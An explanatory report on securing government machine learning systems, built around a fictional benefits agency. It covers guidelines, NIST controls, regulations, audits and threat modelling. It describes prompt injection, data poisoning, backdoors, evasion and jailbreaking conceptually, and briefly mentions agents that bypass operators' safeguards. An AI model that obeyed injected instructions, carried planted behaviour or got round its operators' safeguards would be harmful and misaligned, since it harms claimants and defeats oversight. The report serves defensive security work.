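# Secure-by-design machine learning in government: threat models, secure development and incident response playbooks

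## Machine learning pipelines in public bodies, and what secure by design means

Machine learning is a way of making software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Public bodies use it to sort claims, answer citizens and advise officials. America.gov, a US federal portal that opened in September 2026, answers plain-language questions about government services with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Both are language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Any such service depends on a machine learning pipeline, the chain of steps and systems that turns data into a trained model and the model into a running service.

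Secure by design is the principle that the maker of a system should build security in from the first design decision, rather than add it after release, and take responsibility for the result. The main statement of this principle for machine learning is *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

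### The pipeline of a benefits agency

A fictional benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a day, with about 100,000 attached documents such as payslips and medical letters. It runs two systems. The first is a classifier (a model that sorts or scores cases) that ranks claims for review. The agency trains this model itself and retrains it every month on 300,000 past claims. The second is an assistant, built on a supplier's language model, that summarises the documents for caseworkers.

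| Step | What it produces | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 300,000 past claims, each with the outcome a caseworker recorded | The claims division, with a copy in the data team's storage |
| Obtaining outside models and code | Software libraries; access to the language model | The agency holds the libraries and an access key; the supplier keeps the model |
| Training | The classifier's weights: the numbers learned in training, which together are the model | The data team, on a contractor's servers |
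| Testing | Results and a list of known weaknesses | The test team |
| Release | An approved package of weights, code, settings and prompts | IT operations |
| Service | Claim rankings and document summaries | The caseworkers' system; the supplier also processes the documents |
| Monitoring | Logs of inputs, outputs and errors | The security team, and the supplier for its own part |
| Retraining | A new set of weights each month | The data team |

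The labels in the first row are a by-product of casework. Caseworkers examine most closely the claims that the classifier sent to them, so the model's past rankings influence the training of the next model. Anyone who can alter records in the claims database can also influence the model without changing its code.

The second step determines how much of the system the agency can inspect. NCSC and CISA list the options: train a new model, use an existing one (with or without fine-tuning, which is further training on one's own examples), or reach a model through an external API, an interface that lets one program call another. The agency chose an API for its assistant, so it cannot inspect or repair the weights, and claimants' documents leave its network. With a downloaded model, the documents would stay on the network, but the model file could carry code that runs when a program loads it. The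 guidelines advise scanning such files and opening them in isolation, like any other untrusted software.

Once training ends, the data team should compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. The live service can then check that it is loading the model the testers approved. The agency does no training for the assistant, but it supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The release package includes the prompts because changing one sentence in them can alter the assistant's behaviour as much as new code would. In a US federal agency, a senior official must also formally accept the remaining risk before the system runs, by granting an authorisation to operate.

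Once the system is in service, its logs become a second store of benefits records because they hold what claimants submitted. Staff check the logs for intrusions and drift, which can look alike. Drift is a change over time in the incoming data, or in the relation the model learned, that lowers the model's accuracy. Retraining then starts the chain again. At 10,000 claims a day, the agency receives 300,000 claims every thirty days, so it puts twelve different classifiers into service each year, and a security test of January's model is weak evidence about June's. The supplier may also change the language model on its own schedule. Under the guidelines, suppliers should offer preview access and versioned APIs so that customers can test a change before it reaches them.

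### Why ordinary software security is necessary and not enough

Most of this pipeline's protection comes from ordinary security work. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for CISA by Lai and Spring, argues that AI is a type of software and that its engineers should start with the practices other developers already follow. It calls for public identifiers for vulnerabilities in AI products, memory-safe programming languages for the systems that process model files, and software bills of materials (lists of a product's components) that include models and their data.

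An attacker who wants the classifier to miss a false claim could craft the claim so that the model misjudges it, or could break into the server and change the ranking with methods criminals have used for decades. Because both routes give the same result, Lai and Spring conclude that AI-specific defences matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. They offer reasoning and no incident counts, but it is hard to see how a well-defended model on an unpatched server would help the agency.

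They also accept that a gap remains. Crafted inputs resemble a familiar weakness, the failure to check what a user types, but they can't be screened in the same way. A web form can reject a date of birth that contains letters because a programmer can define a valid date. Nobody can write the equivalent rule for a claim that will mislead the classifier, because the classifier learned how to score claims from data, not from rules that someone wrote. An engineer could read every line of the training code, find it correct, and still release a model that had learned false or planted patterns from the records.

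Fixing a trained model also differs from fixing conventional software. Suppose caseworkers notice that the classifier always ranks claims from one landlord's tenants too low. In conventional software a developer would find the faulty line and change it, but each of the model's scores depends on a great many weights, and usually no single weight represents the landlord. The data team can correct the records and retrain the model, add a rule outside it, or withdraw it. Retraining will also change other scores, which is why NCSC and CISA want providers to treat major updates like new versions and test them accordingly.

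Language models add the risk of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. A well-written program that queries a database sends the command and the applicant's name separately, so the database never executes the name, whatever the applicant typed. A language model processes the agency's instructions, the caseworker's request and the text of a payslip as one sequence, and computes its answer from all of it. Suppliers mark which part is which and train their models to give the marked instructions priority. This training makes a model less likely to follow a sentence buried in a payslip, but cannot rule it out. The agency's assistant processes about 100,000 documents a day, nearly all from outsiders.

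### What is different in government

A public body makes decisions about people who cannot go to another provider, and the law usually requires it to act fairly and give reasons (the next section covers the binding rules). These duties can conflict with security advice. NCSC and CISA recommend outputs that are usable without giving a potential attacker unnecessary detail. A claimant who asks why an official singled out her claim is entitled to some detail, but an organised fraud ring will read the same letter, so the agency must decide in advance what a decision letter discloses. The design also needs a manual fallback, because the agency cannot close while engineers investigate an attack when another 10,000 claims arrive the next morning.

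The records are unusually sensitive, and the model can expose some of them because attackers can sometimes recover training data by querying it. Lai and Spring therefore suggest restricting access to a model as tightly as access to the data behind it. On that view, the classifier's weights need the same protection as 300,000 benefits files, since emailing the weights to a contractor could disclose personal data.

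Old systems and contractors make all of this harder. Many public bodies keep records in software that was built before anyone planned to train models on them. If the claims database does not show who changed a record and when, the data team cannot show that its training set is sound, even with modern tools downstream. The guidelines warn that AI systems are likely to build up a lot of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, because development is fast and few interfaces are settled. The example agency connects this fast-changing software to a database that changes slowly. It also depends on the firm that runs its servers, the supplier of the language model and the volunteers who maintain its software libraries. During an incident, the agency's contracts will determine whether it can get the logs it needs.

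Foreign intelligence services also have reasons to want a public body's records of citizens' addresses, incomes and illnesses, or the ability to interrupt payments, and they do not need the operation to make money. NCSC and CISA tell providers that the sensitivity of their data affects their value as a target, and that the sophistication of attacks depends on the adversary. Safeguards that are adequate for a retailer of the same size may therefore be too weak for a public body.

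### The 2023 guidelines

Secure by design began as an approach to ordinary software. In April 2023 the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency joined the cyber authorities of six other countries in urging manufacturers to ship products that are secure by design and by default, as CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023) records. They were concerned that customers carried too much of the security burden. A product is secure by default if its protective settings are on without the customer doing anything, and CISA says features such as multi-factor authentication and logging should come at no extra cost. In October CISA (2023) announced an update that extended the advice to makers of AI systems and models and expanded on three principles for manufacturers: owning the security outcomes of customers, being radically transparent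 and accountable, and leading from the top. More than 200 software manufacturers have since signed CISA's voluntary pledge, though signing is evidence of intention more than of safer products.

The AI guidelines followed in November. CISA counted 21 agencies and ministries besides itself and the NCSC, drawn from 18 countries in all, and called the result the first agreement of its kind. It covers all types of AI systems, so the example agency's modest classifier is in scope along with the most advanced language models. The advice comes in four stages:

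- **Secure design.** The provider first asks whether AI suits the task at all. It then writes a threat model, an account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by what route, and what will stop them, and chooses a model with that in mind. A simpler model may be the better choice if staff need to explain its outputs.
- **Secure development.** This stage covers suppliers, the protection of models, data and prompts as assets, documentation, and technical debt.
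- **Secure deployment.** The provider protects the infrastructure and the model, prepares for incidents, and releases nothing before a security evaluation.
- **Secure operation and maintenance.** The provider monitors inputs and behaviour, manages updates and shares what it learns.

The guidelines place incident planning in the deployment stage, so an agency that waits until its first incident to write a playbook is acting later than they recommend. A playbook is a prepared set of steps for one kind of incident, with named people and decision points.

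An organisation's responsibilities depend on whether it is a provider or a user. The provider handles data, development, deployment and maintenance, while the user supplies inputs and receives outputs. NCSC and CISA admit that this division fits fewer and fewer systems, since providers build on other firms' models and services. The example agency is a provider of both its systems, because the definition includes a public authority that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. But it is a user in relation to the supplier of its language model. The guidelines make the supplier responsible for the security of those further down the supply chain, because users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. If the supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell the agency what risk the agency is accepting and how to use the component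 safely. The agency has the same responsibilities to its caseworkers. Under the guidelines, it should treat the risks as critical, because a compromise could leak sensitive data and have legal consequences.

The document is advice agreed by agencies that see many attacks, and it cites research for some of the threats, including model theft through repeated queries. It doesn't measure how far any of its recommendations lowers risk. Much of it asks for "appropriate" checks or restrictions, which auditors can't test until someone turns them into controls, meaning specific technical or organisational safeguards that can be checked. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, firms whose responsibilities it describes. It also acknowledges that the approach takes significant resources throughout a system's life, which will be an immediate concern for an agency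 with a fixed budget.

### The issuing bodies, and the change from AI to SI

Five bodies publish most of the guidance that a public-sector security team will meet.

- **CISA**, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, is the national cyber defence agency and coordinates the security of critical infrastructure.
- **NSA**, the National Security Agency, is the US signals intelligence service, and its AI security centre led the guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that run systems built elsewhere.
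- **NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and frameworks, among them the Secure Software Development Framework with which the 2023 guidelines align.
- **NCSC** is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and has its own set of principles for machine learning.
- **ASD**, the Australian Signals Directorate, is Australia's signals intelligence agency and includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which co-signed the guidelines.

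On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged and keeps the existing statutory definition. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains. A classifier that ranks benefit claims is therefore "super intelligence" in federal usage, regardless of its capability.

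The order has had little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. The order requires the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, and if Congress adopted one, existing laws could cover a different set of systems. After the November midterm elections, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory, but neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

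Security teams looking for current US guidance have to search for both "AI" and "super intelligence", because the names have changed and older documents keep their old titles. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By October 2026, ExecutiveGov was reporting on incident guidance from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Renaming can also break software. Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* draws on an internal NASA schedule for the change and describes one planned technical update that NASA expects to disrupt existing software integrations. An agency that renames a data field or web address in its own pipeline should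 test that change like any other.

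## The rules public bodies work under, and how far they follow them

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires the head of every US federal agency to protect the agency's information in proportion to the harm that a breach could cause. The law applies to classifiers and language models that handle federal records, just as it applies to payroll systems. FISMA does not prescribe particular safeguards. NIST writes the standards, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the agencies, and each agency's inspector general evaluates its security programme once a year. The 2023 guidelines are not binding, so US agencies have to use this older process to turn their advice into controls.

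### From the statute to an authorisation to operate

NIST's risk management framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Most of the later work depends on the categorise step. In that step, under a mandatory federal standard called FIPS 199, the agency rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, each as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings sets the category for the whole system.

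Suppose the example agency is a US federal body and rates its classifier moderate on all three counts. It judges that a leak of medical letters or a month of wrong rankings would do claimants serious harm, but not the severe or catastrophic harm that defines the high category. Another agency with the same files might judge differently.

The category determines the baseline, which is a starting set of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The catalogue holds about a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families, and the moderate baseline contains nearly 300 of them. Each control has a short code and a requirement, often with a blank for the agency to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. The agency then tailors the set to its system. After staff have put the controls in place and an assessor has tested them, a senior official reads the results and decides whether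 to grant the authorisation to operate.

### One control on the claims classifier

AC-06, least privilege, is in the moderate baseline. It allows users, and the programs that act for them, only the access their tasks require. NIST (2026) extends this control from people to services, models and pipelines in a draft for predictive AI, meaning models that score or forecast instead of producing text. It suggests giving the training pipeline, the live service and the monitoring software separate identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

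Imagine that the data team has been running everything under one account. The live service handles material from outsiders all day, and an intruder who broke into it could use that account to rewrite the training records or replace the weights. To implement AC-06, the agency creates three accounts:

- The training account reads the month's 300,000 claims and writes a candidate model to a holding area.
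- The service account reads the approved weights and writes claim rankings.
- The monitoring account reads logs and raises alerts.

Only IT operations can move a model from the holding area into service, so no single account can both produce a model and release it.

The assessor reads the access list, asks the contractor which people have administrator rights on its servers, and then logs in as the live service and tries to overwrite the weights. The attempt fails, but she finds that one of the contractor's administrators can still write to every area, and the contractor needs two months to fix this. The agency records the weakness and the date the fix is due in its plan of action and milestones, which is its running list of outstanding repairs. The authorising official can refuse to let the system run, or accept the risk for two months on condition that someone reviews that administrator's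 sessions every day.

Monitoring, the last step, is harder for machine learning than for most software because the agency can't reassess nearly 300 controls after every monthly retraining. The agency could reasonably treat retraining with the same code and data source as a routine change and send anything larger back to the authorising official. However, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and its draft widens the required impact analysis (CM-04) to cover the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. The agency therefore still needs test results for small changes.

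Least privilege limits who can reach the training pipeline, but authorised people can still put false data into it. A caseworker who is allowed to record outcomes can record false ones, and the training account will read them as normal. Other controls have to check the data these people enter.

### The AI-specific layers

The draft is part of NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. An overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments to the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST plans an overview and four overlay volumes, covering predictive AI, generative AI, agents (language models that can act through tools) and AI developers. One of its sample cases for predictive AI is a recruitment system much like the example agency's classifier, which screens CVs from the public and learns from later hiring decisions. The generative volume would cover the assistant, and the developers'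 volume may also apply because the agency trains the classifier itself.

Six of the eleven controls the draft details are outside the moderate baseline, including threat modelling by developers and measures to stop anyone extracting a model or its training data through ordinary use. An agency that stops at the baseline can therefore obtain its authorisation without doing either. Yet the overlay as drafted would give an assessor little more to test. For ten of the eleven controls, NIST adjusts only the discussion, the explanatory text beside the requirement, and often just asks organisations to "consider" things there. For vulnerability scanning, NIST also specifies that scans take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk, and an assessor can check those dates. The draft lists 48 more candidate controls, including provenance, output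 filtering and fail-safe procedures, which NIST has not yet tailored.

The project has run late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. In early December 2026, the newest overlay text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was still the January outline. NIST had renamed the project in October to comply with the order on "super intelligence". Agencies may adopt whichever suggestions they find useful.

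*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is more general and sets out outcomes instead of controls. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI. The profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in each focus area, with 1 for the outcomes to address first. The example agency could use these priorities to decide which controls to fund first, but they don't specify what an engineer should configure.

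The profile is an initial preliminary draft, a stage before NIST's usual public draft, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary, but it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs, according to *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, published by Mondaq.

SP 800-218A is further along. NIST finished it in July 2024 as a supplement to the Secure Software Development Framework, for people who build or buy generative models. It adds practices that ordinary software doesn't need, such as confirming the integrity of training data before use. It is voluntary too. A mapping to the SP 800-53 controls that assessors test was still waiting for resources when NIST (2025) described the plan, so an agency that adopts SP 800-218A has to match the practices to those controls itself.

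OMB's two memoranda of April 2025 bind federal agencies. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the practices, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. OMB presumes that systems used to decide access to benefits are high-impact. The example agency could argue that its classifier only chooses which claims a person reads first, but that argument is weak if low-ranked claims go through with little scrutiny. M-25-22, on purchasing, requires contract terms that, among other things, bar suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent.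 Both memoranda deal more with performance, rights and procurement than with attackers, so an agency can comply with them and still have an insecure pipeline.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure-by-design AI and for federal incident response to include AI, but it creates no duty that an assessor could check. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models, which NIST described as progress on the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are for developers whose agents act without instruction and bypass an operator's safeguards, a problem that the example agency's supplier is more likely to face than the agency itself.

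President Trump's newer order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has more legal force. It gave CISA 30 days from 2 June to release binding directives and other guidance for defending civilian federal systems, and FISMA requires civilian agencies to obey such directives. The order also sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before they release such models to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The classified process measures a model's skill at hacking, not whether a sentence in a payslip can mislead the model, so a buyer should not treat it as a safety certificate.

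### The United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union

British central government has had a Secure by Design approach since 2024. Departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow ten principles when they deliver digital services, including a named owner for cyber risk, a small attack surface and continuous assurance. The requirement is government policy, not statute. Unlike the American process, it has no single moment of authorisation, because the risk owner is supposed to keep making decisions throughout the project. This suits a model that changes every month, but it leaves auditors without a single approval to check.

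The principles apply to all digital services. For AI, the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that run from design to end of life. The 2023 guidelines have four stages and don't include end of life, which matters to the example agency because it has old weights to dispose of every month. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary unless a buyer writes it into a contract.

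Australia's process resembles the American one. ASD's Information Security Manual draws its risk management steps from NIST's framework, and it also ends in an authorisation to operate followed by monitoring. Government policy requires most Commonwealth departments and agencies to use the manual. ASD added controls for language models to it in 2024, before NIST began its overlays. One of these controls calls for developers to measure how improbable a prompt's wording is, to catch the strings of near-gibberish that some attacks use. An assessor can verify that check, but it would miss a malicious instruction in plain English. Australia also has a separate mandatory policy on responsible AI in government, which deals mainly with accountability and transparency.

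In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists the attacks that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which a model's outputs distort its later inputs. The example agency's classifier has such a loop, although lawyers could dispute whether its monthly retraining counts as continuing to learn.

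Systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits are on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The obligations for these systems were to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law covers. The word "appropriate" needs as much interpretation in the act as in the 2023 guidelines. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail, so following ETSI's standard does not by itself create a presumption that a system complies.

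| Text | Status in December 2026 | What a body like the example agency owes |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA, FIPS 199 and the SP 800-53 baselines | Binding on US federal agencies | A tested set of controls and a signed authorisation |
| COSAiS overlays | Draft outline; voluntary | Nothing |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; voluntary | Nothing |
| SP 800-218A | Final; voluntary | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |
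| OMB M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Binding on US federal agencies | Minimum practices for high-impact AI; contract terms |
| AI Action Plan | Policy plan | Nothing directly |
| UK Secure by Design approach | Mandatory by policy for central government | Evidence against ten principles |
| UK AI code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |
| Australian manual and AI policy | Mandatory by policy for most Commonwealth bodies | An authorisation; named officials for AI |
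| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law; duties for benefits systems start 2 December 2027 | Preparation now, compliance from that date |

The three most useful American texts on securing a model are all voluntary, and two are drafts. A US agency can still make their contents binding on itself by writing them into its security plan. If the example agency's plan includes separate pipeline identities, the assessor will test them and the authorising official will see the result.

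### What auditors have found

Most of the evidence on compliance concerns ordinary cyber security. US inspectors general rate each agency's programme on a five-level scale and generally consider it effective at level four. For fiscal year 2020, they judged the programmes of 7 of the 23 large civilian agencies effective, according to *Preliminary Results Show That Agencies' Implementation of FISMA Requirements Was Inconsistent* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The figure covers nearly all large civilian agencies, but it is old. The ratings also measure the maturity of programmes, and a well-run programme can contain a badly defended system. FISMA requires inspectors to test only a representative subset of systems, so a classifier could run for years before anyone selected it for testing.

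The UK's National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government systems in 2024 and found significant gaps, with several fundamental controls at low levels of maturity. Departments were also running at least 228 legacy systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. The 58 systems were not a random sample, so the findings can't show how common such gaps are across government, but departments had the strongest reasons to protect these systems.

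Australian agencies report their own progress on eight basic measures, such as patching and multi-factor authentication. In *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) found that 15 per cent had reached the required level on all eight, down from 25 per cent the year before. ASD had tightened the requirements between the two reports, which probably explains some of the fall. Self-reported figures are more likely to overstate an agency's security than to understate it.

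In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI at 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of them. These errors and omissions affect security directly, because an agency cannot categorise a system that is missing from its records. GAO later found, in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies it studied rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

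The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found that the tax office had 43 models in production in May 2024 and had not completed its own required data ethics assessment for about three-quarters of them. If staff skip an assessment their own organisation requires, there is little reason to expect them to apply a voluntary NIST draft.

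These audits indicate that many public bodies have not finished the ordinary security work that AI-specific controls depend on. None of them tested whether a model withstood poisoned records or whether an assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in a document.

### The dispute over supplier attestations

An agency can assess its own servers, but it usually can't inspect how a supplier writes software. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and several federal agencies installed it. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on software supply chains. From September 2022 OMB required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using a product. In it, the producer stated that it followed secure practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The rule covered software developed after 14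 September 2022 and major new versions of older products, according to Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The White House approved a common form in March 2024, and CISA opened a repository for completed forms later that month, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

The mandate ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB's director, Vought (2026), rescinded the 2022 memorandum and its 2023 companion in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their own risks. They may still use the form and ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, but they don't have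 to do either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a move away from a standardised, government-wide approach.

Critics of the old rule had practical complaints. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies kept sending extra questions after the common form was introduced. He said companies reported that agencies had asked them to vouch for products well past the end of their supported life. A supplier could not honestly vouch for a product it no longer supported. Firms with many products and versions also had many forms to complete. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, argued that the work diverted resources from managing real risk.

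Nicholas Leiserson, a cyber official in the Biden White House, disputes that the form was burdensome. He pointed out in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo* that the government estimated three hours and 20 minutes per form. His main argument is that a signed statement makes it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that failed to do what it promised. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Cybersecurity Dive that fear of such claims was "the real burden". If Lewis is right, the fear that made suppliers dislike signing the form was also affecting their behaviour. Leiserson also argues that federal purchasing power improves the products that everyone else buys.

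A comparison of flaws or breaches in attested and unattested software would settle the matter, but neither side has produced one. The form applied for less than two years, which left little time to gather the data. It is therefore accurate to call the mandate "unproven", but the agency-by-agency approach that replaced it is equally unproven.

The stronger objection to the change is that many agencies may be unable to do the work it leaves them. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software transparency, wrote that the form was meant to help agencies without the resources to design their own approach. An earlier GAO audit, *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020), supports him. It checked 23 civilian agencies against seven basic practices for managing technology suppliers. None had fully implemented all seven, and 14 had implemented none. Some may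 have improved since, but most would have to improve a lot to write good assurance policies unaided. Suppliers may not gain much either. Schwartz, who described the form's faults, also warned that suppliers' burden could grow if every agency asks for something different.

The example agency would have learned little about its language model from the old form. The form was based on the general framework, not on SP 800-218A, so a supplier could have signed it truthfully without checking its training data for tampering. A bill of materials that lists only software has a similar gap. For cloud services, Vought usefully adds that an agency asking for a bill of materials should specify the live production environment, so that the list describes what is running.

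A government-wide standard may return in another form. When Cybersecurity Dive reported on the dispute, the administration was revising how agencies certify technology for use, and the result could include new software security requirements. For now, the agency has to decide for itself what evidence to demand from the supplier of its assistant.

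## Building a threat model for a government AI system

The example agency can't decide what evidence to demand from its supplier until it knows which attacks and failures would hurt it most. A threat model sets these out in writing. NCSC and CISA ask providers to assess what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if someone compromised an AI component or it behaved unexpectedly, and to document their decisions. They leave the procedure to the provider. Most established methods follow much the same sequence:

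1. Draw the data flows and mark where trust changes.
2. List the assets.
3. List the attackers, with their aims and access.
4. Enumerate the attacks and failures.
5. Rank them.
6. Assign controls.
7. Record what risk remains and who accepts it.
8. Set the events that force a review.

The example agency has its data team meet with a caseworker, a fraud investigator, an engineer from the contractor and the official who will have to accept the remaining risk. The caseworker and the investigator know how claimants behave, and the engineers usually don't.

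### Drawing the system and listing its assets

The team follows one payslip through the system. A claimant uploads it to the public portal, which puts it in a document store. The assistant's software sends the text to the supplier's language model and receives a summary. A caseworker reads the summary, decides the claim and records an outcome in the claims database. At the end of the month, the training account copies that outcome, along with the rest of the 300,000 claims, to the contractor's servers, where the data team trains the next classifier.

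Next the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where data moves between people or machines that the agency trusts to different degrees. The portal and the link to the supplier are obvious boundaries, but the point where the summary comes back from the supplier is easier to overlook. The supplier's model generates the summary from text that a claimant supplied, so the team should trust the summary no more than the payslip, even if the supplier is reputable. Another boundary lies between the claims database and the training set, because a false outcome that affects only one claim in the database can influence how the classifier ranks thousands once it enters the training set.

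NCSC and CISA suggest including models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments in the asset list. The test team's record of known weaknesses belongs on the list because it would save an attacker weeks of work. The agency also counts paying the right people on time as an asset, although it isn't stored on a server.

### Who attacks, and with what access

NIST's reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a report numbered AI 100-2. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's access and knowledge. They name four goals:

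- **Availability breakdown** denies other people timely and reliable use of the system.
- **Integrity violation** makes the system produce the output the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise** reveals the training data, the model itself or, in a language model's case, documents it can reach.
- **Misuse enablement** applies only to generative models, and means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

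| Attack | Goal | Stage | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning: degrading the whole model | Availability | Training | Training data or weights |
| Targeted poisoning: changing the result for a few chosen cases | Integrity | Training | Some training records |
| Backdoor poisoning: planting a response to a trigger | Integrity | Training and service | Training data and later inputs |
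| Evasion: altering an input so that the model misjudges it | Integrity | Service | The input, often with repeated queries |
| Membership inference and data reconstruction: learning whose records trained the model, or what they contained | Privacy | Service | Queries |
| Model extraction: copying the model through its answers | Privacy | Service | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection: placing instructions in material the model reads | Availability, integrity or privacy | Service | A document or web page |
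| Jailbreaking: talking a model out of its restrictions | Misuse | Service | Queries |

The stage at which an attack occurs determines where a control must be placed. For example, a check on the portal cannot remove a false pattern that the classifier has already learned. The attacker's goal affects how visible the attack is. Availability poisoning usually causes a large fall in accuracy, while targeted poisoning can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

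Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know about the model. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers can often only submit inputs and see results, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Recent black-box techniques can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. A single claimant can't do that, because she submits one claim and learns the decision weeks later without seeing a score. A fraud ring that files hundreds of claims can learn more, and an employee with access to the classifier's test interface could run 1,000 trial claims in an afternoon. Anyone who copies the model's weights becomes a white-box attacker.

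Attackers in documented cases have mostly used crude methods, so a team that prepares only for mathematically sophisticated attacks would overlook the ones it is most likely to meet. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US state workforce agencies used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, but prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers who examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence found that attackers had altered 100 of them by cropping, masking or blurring.

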